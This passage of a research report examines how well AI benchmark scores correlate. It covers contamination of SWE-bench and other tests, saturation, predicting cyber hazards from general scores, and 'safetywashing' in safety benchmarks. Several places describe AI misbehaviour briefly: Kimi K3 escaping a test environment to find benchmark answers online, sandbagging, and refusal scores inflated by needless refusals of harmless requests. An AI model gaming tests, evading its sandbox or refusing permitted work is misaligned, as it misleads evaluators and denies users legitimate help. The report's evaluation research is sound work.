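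Gaps of this size could reorder closely matched models. GPT-5.5 and the open model GLM-5.1 have almost the same overall pass rate (75.3% and 75.6%). If each had the average gap for its group, GPT-5.5 would lead by about 2 points on the public half and trail by nearly 3 on the private half.

The gaps could have causes other than contamination, and Bandi and colleagues treat them as a reason for further checks rather than as evidence of contamination. Even a random split can leave one half a little easier. For a model that passes 65% of the tasks, the difference between two halves of 500 tasks each has a standard error of 3 points. Since every model is tested on the same two halves, an easier public half would raise nearly all the gaps together.

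A difference in difficulty that affected all models equally would not explain why the gaps cluster by developer. But models from one developer often fail on the same tasks, so OpenAI's six results are not independent evidence. One of the six, o3 Pro, is unlikely to have trained on the public tasks, because OpenAI released it in June 2025 and the MCP-Atlas paper did not appear until February 2026. Yet its gap is at least 7 points. The public half may contain more of the kinds of tasks OpenAI's models are good at.

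### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified and abandoned it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as "increasingly contaminated" and recommends SWE-Bench Pro instead. Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that frontier models reproduced details of the solutions word for word when given only a task's identifier.

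OpenAI's other reason was faulty tests. It audited 138 of the 500 tasks, choosing those that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could score at most about 84%. Progress had already slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

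Contamination and faulty tests can make each other worse. Some tests require a detail that the task description doesn't mention, such as a particular way of implementing the fix. A model trained on the original solution is more likely to include that detail. By early 2026, the leading models were within a point of one another on this benchmark, so passing a few such tasks could decide the ranking. Epoch AI has also reviewed the benchmark and now labels it "Flawed" in its benchmark database entry, *SWE-bench Verified*.

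Faulty tests can change rankings even when nobody has trained on the answers. Jarmak cites work by Yu and colleagues, who strengthened the tests in two versions of SWE-bench and found 345 incorrect solutions that had passed the original tests. Correcting those results changed 29 rankings.

The replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, had similar problems. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark in July 2026 after an audit estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. A study that switched from the old benchmark to SWE-Bench Pro could therefore find a different correlation with other tests for the same models, just because the two benchmarks have different faults.

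### Do private benchmarks stay useful for longer?

If contamination were the main reason that scores approach the ceiling, private benchmarks should saturate more slowly than public ones. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 60 benchmarks, 29 of which showed high or very high saturation, and found no meaningful difference between public and private ones. A benchmark's age and number of questions predicted saturation more consistently than whether its questions were public.

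This is weak counter-evidence because only four of the benchmarks were private. Even if none of the four had been saturated, compared with 29 of the 56 public ones, a result that extreme would arise by chance about 6% of the time. A simple count therefore could not have shown a significant advantage for private tests.

The measure of saturation is also sensitive to a technical choice. It is

saturation index = exp(−R²)

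where R is the difference between the best and fifth-best models' scores, divided by the standard error of that difference. An index near 1 means that the top models are too close to tell apart. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error as if each benchmark had only the square root of its real number of questions.

For example, on a 400-question benchmark where the best model scores 80% and the fifth-best scores 75%, the study's formula gives an index of 0.87. That counts as high saturation, although the best model still fails a fifth of the questions. With the ordinary standard error, the index would be 0.06, which counts as low. When the team used the ordinary standard error for all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same category, but the benchmarks' order on the index changed little.

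A much larger study of this kind still would not settle whether contamination weakens correlations. Real improvement should saturate private benchmarks too, so similar saturation rates on public and private benchmarks would suggest that leaked questions are not the main cause of high scores. But the top models could score close to one another on both kinds of benchmark and still rank differently on each.

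### What a gap can and cannot reveal

Jarmak defines a model's inflation gap as its score on a public test minus its score on a matched private one. The gap can include more than the effect of memorized answers. For example, it may reflect a coding agent's familiarity with the public projects, or its developers may have tried many versions and kept those that scored best on the public test.

Differences in difficulty are harder to rule out. Jarmak discusses a comparison by Prathifkumar and colleagues in which models did about three times as well on SWE-bench Verified as on other tasks from popular Python projects, and were six times as good at finding the right file to edit. But the study did not establish that the individual tasks were equally hard, so the ratios can't be read as a measure of contamination.

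Matching a new test carefully to the original helps. Haimes and colleagues, whose work Jarmak also describes, built a replication of a question-answering benchmark that had to pass four statistical tests of similarity to the original. Of the 20 models tested, some still scored up to 16 points higher on the public version. When the two versions are matched this closely, differences between models in the size of the gap are better evidence of contamination than the average gap, because a small remaining difference in difficulty would shift most models' scores in the same direction.

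Replications also become less useful over time. To test commercial models, Zhang, Da and colleagues had to send GSM1k's questions to the companies that run the models and trust them not to train on the questions. They held back some problems in case a company did, and promised to publish the whole set by June 2025, so developers of newer models could have trained on it.

The largest weakness of these audits is that they miss training on the test task. If a developer trains a model on 100,000 newly written arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K, the model will do better on both GSM8K and GSM1k, so the gap between them will stay near zero. The equal-practice experiments suggest that such training can raise scores by tens of points, far more than any gap in the GSM1k study. The search for inflated AIME 2025 scores has the same weakness.

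GSM8K's near-perfect agreement with GSM1k is therefore little evidence of whether developers' preparation has weakened GSM8K's correlation with tests of science or programming. Researchers could learn more by correlating both versions with those tests, using the same models. If leaked questions had weakened the correlations, GSM1k should correlate better with those tests than GSM8K does. If training on similar problems had weakened them, both versions would correlate equally poorly with those tests.

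## What weaker correlations mean for measuring dangerous capabilities and safety

Governments and developers sometimes infer from a model's general scores whether it could do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network. Weak correlations make this inference less reliable. Researchers also compare safety benchmarks with general scores to check that the safety benchmarks measure something other than capability. A weak correlation suggests that they do, but it can also come from noise, scores near the maximum or narrow training.

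### Predicting a hazard from general scores

If general scores correlate with hazard test scores at r, the errors in predicting the hazard scores from the general scores have a standard deviation √(1 − r²) times that of the hazard scores. Suppose models average 30% on a hypothetical hazard test, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and evaluators consider 60% dangerous. The table uses the mean correlations Krakauer reported for his last three periods and assumes that the errors are normally distributed.

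| r | Unexplained spread | Standard deviation of the errors | Chance that a model predicted to score 40% scores 60% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 44% | 8.7 points | 1% |
| 0.73 | 68% | 13.7 points | 7% |
| 0.43 | 90% | 18.1 points | 13% |

Krakauer's correlations are between single benchmarks. An index of many benchmarks predicts better because averaging cancels much of their noise. If every pair of benchmarks, including the hazard test, correlates at r, then an index of very many benchmarks leaves an unexplained spread of √(1 − r), which is 32%, 52% and 75% for the three rows. A fall in r from 0.90 to 0.73 would still make the prediction errors about 60% larger.

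That increase holds if hazard scores vary as much as before. If range restriction alone had lowered the correlations, a good index's errors would stay the same size in points. Uneven preparation for the hazard test, or for the benchmarks in the index, would make the errors larger.

Scores on a nearly saturated general test are poor predictors of dangerous capabilities. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published results for seven models that all scored between 85.5% and 90.2% on MMLU-Pro but ranged from 16.7% to 73.5% on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. Cybench scores correlate at only 0.27 with MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.56 with GPQA and 0.80 with CVE-Bench, a test of attacking web applications. With only seven models, these correlations are very uncertain, but anyone choosing a model by its MMLU-Pro score would have missed most of the difference in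 hacking skill.

### Hacking skills that departed from the trend

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described as a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

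The index mostly measures exploitation, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organizations was 262% above their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic's program included up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so higher spending could explain much of the rise. In curl, which had already been heavily checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

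This case doesn't show that hacking skill has become less correlated with general capability, because Epoch AI compared Mythos Preview with the earlier trend in cyber scores, not with the cyber score that its general ability would predict. If its general ability had jumped just as far, the correlation would be intact. A forecast based only on the date would have been too low whether or not the correlation had weakened.

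Saturation also hid part of the jump. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both scored near the ceiling on several of the tests that people first used to compare them, so they looked about equally capable. Harder tests released later showed a large gap. A hazard test can therefore agree well with a general index and still miss the most important difference between models.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, appeared to depart from the trend in the other direction. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly tested it on ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and it scored 32% (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most cyber-capable models did so on 20 tasks on average.

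The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that those leading models averaged 76.2% and contrasts the gap with Kimi K3's strong general results. It suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Claude models, whose filters block advanced hacking requests. Such training would produce this kind of negative residual, but the evidence is circumstantial. The comparison exaggerates the gap because the institutes compared Kimi K3 with the models that were best at hacking, not with models of similar general ability.

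Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a more direct test of what hazard-related training data contributes. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training so that the downloadable model would be less useful to attackers. The model still scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

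| Model | Score on Moonshot's exploit test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the test, in which the model gets a program's source code, its compiled form and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and has three attempts to take control. Moonshot found that this skill rose steadily with further training, and traced it to security content in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both but kept the general coding tasks.

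Filtering lowered the score by 9.5 points, but the released model kept about 48 of the 57 points that the unfiltered version had gained over Kimi K3. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from training that Moonshot kept, which suggests a close link between coding and hacking. Some security material may also have passed through the filter.

Even the 9.5-point drop is uncertain. All four scores are consistent with a test of 21 tasks on which the models solved 7, 19, 17 and 18. If the test is that small, the model solved only two fewer tasks after the removal, which could easily be chance, and DeepSeek's lead is one task. The rise from Kimi K3 is too large to dismiss as chance. The case shows that a developer can try to lower one hazardous skill separately, which would weaken that skill's correlation with general scores if only some developers did it, but it is weak evidence of how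 far the skill can fall.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

A strong correlation is useful for predicting hazards but awkward for a safety benchmark. If larger models automatically score higher on it, a company can present an ordinary capability gain as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave this practice its name and proposed a test for it:

1. Score a set of models on capability benchmarks and use the first principal component as each model's capabilities score.
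2. Score the same models on a safety benchmark, arranged so that higher means safer.
3. Calculate Spearman's ρ between the two.

The study used 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and MATH. The first component captured 70.8% of the variance among 26 chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models. The study classed correlations below 0.40 as low, while the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average among the chat models.

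| Type of safety benchmark | Example | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Questions for research on supervising stronger models | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Tricky or altered text | ANLI | 0.82 |
| Bias in hiring, medical and similar decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
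| Calibration, or whether confidence matches accuracy | RMS calibration error | 0.20 |
| Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | Human-written jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Not repeating a user's mistaken view | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP, biosecurity | −0.88 |

About half the benchmarks closely tracked capability. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of a model's knowledge of ethics tend to do so, while tests of its behavior may not, but they warn against relying on such distinctions without measuring the correlations. For example, two measures are both called calibration, but one of them, the Brier score, also rewards accuracy and correlated with it at 0.96.

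On WMDP, higher scores mean less hazardous knowledge, so its negative correlation with general capability means that more capable models had more knowledge that could help with weapons. The correlations for the biological, chemical and cyber sections were between −0.81 and −0.88. By the formula above, general capability left roughly 48% to 58% of the spread in scores unexplained. General scores were therefore a reasonable guide to this kind of knowledge in 2024, although WMDP uses multiple-choice questions and doesn't test whether a model can carry out an attack.

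The low correlations are less certain than they look in the table. With 26 models, Discrim-Eval's correlation of 0.33 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.07 to 0.64, so it could be nearly unrelated to capability or almost as closely related as the average capability benchmark. A safety property can be important and still correlate highly with capability. Ren and colleagues argue that such a property will probably improve as models do, so safety researchers might do more good elsewhere.

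### Low correlations without safer models

Ren and colleagues state that a low correlation with capability does not show that a benchmark is good. Training for a safety test can lower the correlation without making models safer. Suppose a truthfulness test correlates with capability at 0.80, and developers then train on similar questions in amounts unrelated to their models' capability. If this training adds three times as much variance as the scores had before, the correlation falls to 0.80/√(1 + 3), or 0.40. The test now looks much less related to capability, though the models may be no more truthful outside it.

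Less preparation is enough to lower the test's correlation if the developers of weaker models prepare more. If preparation adds only as much variance as the test originally had, but correlates with capability at −0.5, the test's correlation falls to 0.27.

The simplest shortcut to a good score on a refusal test is to train a model to refuse anything that resembles the test's questions. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that models that scored better on refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on tests of answering harmless ones. Developers who report only refusal tests could therefore show an improvement that comes partly from needless refusals.

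Some scoring rules reward even cruder shortcuts. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, in which a model reads 571 records of agents' actions and decides which are unsafe. Always answering "unsafe" gets 0.690 on the benchmark's main measure, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models. Another measure, the share of harmless records that a model recognizes as harmless, has a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU. That is low enough to pass the test in *Safetywashing* easily, but a model that always answered "harmless" would get a perfect score.

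A model can also look safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm asks agents to carry out harmful tasks. Wang and colleagues scored safety on it as one minus the fraction of a task's criteria that the agent meets, so failing at a task raises the score just as refusing does. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest score of 18 models, 0.89, but it also had one of the lowest GPQA scores, and on R-Judge it recognized only 4% of the harmless records as harmless.

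Ceilings lower correlations for safety benchmarks too. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on *Anthropic Red Team*, a set of prompts intended to provoke harmful answers. Such a test could correlate weakly with capability even if capability explained most of the real differences in safety between models.

### Newer evidence on safety scores

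Desai and colleagues come closest to repeating the *Safetywashing* study on newer models. They tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and kept the 48 benchmarks that were neither saturated nor distorted by formatting problems. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability scores than to one another, although the relation was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour.

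The main disagreement is over bias, where Ren and colleagues had found mostly low correlations. The choice of measure explains part of the disagreement. BBQ tests whether a model relies on stereotypes. In Ren and colleagues' study, scores on the half of its questions that state the answer correlated with capability at 0.77, while scores on the ambiguous half correlated at −0.37. Desai and colleagues found that overall BBQ accuracy agreed more with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. This overall accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

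They also found that benchmarks scored by a language model agreed with one another more than benchmarks on the same safety topic did. This is a problem for the *Safetywashing* test, since a safety benchmark scored this way might correlate weakly with multiple-choice capability tests just because the scoring differs.

When Desai and colleagues analyzed models from before and after October 2024 separately, their main findings held in both groups. This is some evidence that the pattern of agreement between benchmarks has lasted. But with 27 models in one group and 26 in the other, a moderate change in individual correlations would be hard to detect.

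Correlations between safety benchmarks can also mislead when the sample is small. In the first seven models that Wang and colleagues tested, safety scores on AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64 with how well models recognized harmless records in R-Judge, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random seven-model subsets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, about as many as we would expect if the scores were unrelated.

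Safety tests disagree partly because they measure different things. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzed 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and found three factors: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and harm that depends on context. A developer can improve one without improving the others, so a single safety score would hide more than a single capability score does.

### Four ways to reduce the risk

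| Response | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct tests of each hazard | Expert-built tasks and long test runs | They cover only the hazards that evaluators thought of |
| Private tests that change regularly | New questions for every round | Scores from different rounds are hard to compare |
| Equal tuning before testing | Training data, computing power and access to every model's weights | The results describe a retrained model, not the released one |
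| Residuals reported beside an index | Little beyond the existing scores | A high residual may be a real skill or preparation for the test |

Direct tests depend least on correlations. UK AISI and CAISI also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack against a company network of about 20 computers, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, each of up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). This result is more specific than any general score could be. But the network had no active defenders, and its designers had deliberately included a way to attack it.

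A failure in a direct test is also weaker evidence than a success. Zero full successes in 41 ExploitBench tasks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. The result can quickly go out of date, as the rise from Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro shows.

Private tests prevent memorization of the questions and cheating during the test. Constantin notes that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. But private tests do not detect training on similar tasks. If evaluators rotate the questions, a new round may also be harder or easier than the last, so they need to reuse some questions or retest some older models to compare scores across rounds.

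Equal tuning, which made capability rankings agree much better, suits open-weight models because anyone who downloads one can train it further. Evaluators could use it on Kimi K3.1 Pro to test how easily an attacker could restore the skills that Moonshot tried to remove. But they would be creating a more dangerous model and would have to keep it secure. Equal tuning is unsuitable for measuring refusals because the extra training would change the behaviour they want to measure.

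Residuals take the least work of the four. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a working version for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. This version keeps each benchmark's difficulty fixed and re-estimates a model's capability from its scores in one field. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and an overall score of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with an overall score of 160. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks because the general index included almost none.

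Epoch AI rescales each field's scores using the same two reference models as the general index. A single model that is unusually good at hacking will stand out, but if all models improved faster at hacking than at everything else, the rescaling would hide that trend. Evaluators therefore need to report the raw hazard scores as well.

Wang and colleagues compared safety tests by removing the part of each ranking that MMLU and GPQA predicted, then correlating the residuals. AgentHarm still correlated with a separate jailbreak test at 0.72, with an interval of 0.17 to 0.97, so the two tests probably share something beyond general knowledge. Both measure compliance with harmful requests, so this doesn't establish that either measures safety more broadly.

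Evaluators can make repeated testing cheaper by choosing each question based on the model's previous answers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found that about ten such questions were enough for several benchmarks, which cut costs by 97% to 99%. The method can also detect simple forms of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. But it selects questions using patterns in earlier models' answers, so it may be least accurate for a model whose safety training has broken those patterns.

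### The case for keeping a general index

A general index can still help evaluators decide which models to test directly. In the invented example above, if they skipped the direct test only for models whose index score implied a chance of a dangerous score below 1%, they would have to test 29% of models at r = 0.90, 55% at 0.73 and 92% at 0.43. The index is therefore still useful after a moderate fall in the correlation, but it saves almost no work at 0.43.

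An index may also warn of hazards that nobody has written a test for. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes the trend in its capabilities index as very useful for detecting whether AI progress has sped up. Anthropic included an internal version of the index in the safety-policy evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, according to the technical note *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. An unexpected jump in the index would be a reason to repeat the direct tests, even if nobody knew which abilities had improved.

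The essay *General capability* objects that benchmarks may show only which model is better, not by how much. If so, a steeper line on the index might not mean that progress had accelerated. This is a serious objection to measuring the speed of progress, but choosing which models to test directly requires only a reliable ranking and past data on how often models at each level proved dangerous.

Specialized models are a greater problem. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model can have a low general index and still be very capable in its own field. A model trained mainly for hacking or biology could therefore fall below the threshold for testing. Evaluators can reduce that risk by testing any model whose training data or intended use involves a hazardous field, whatever its index.
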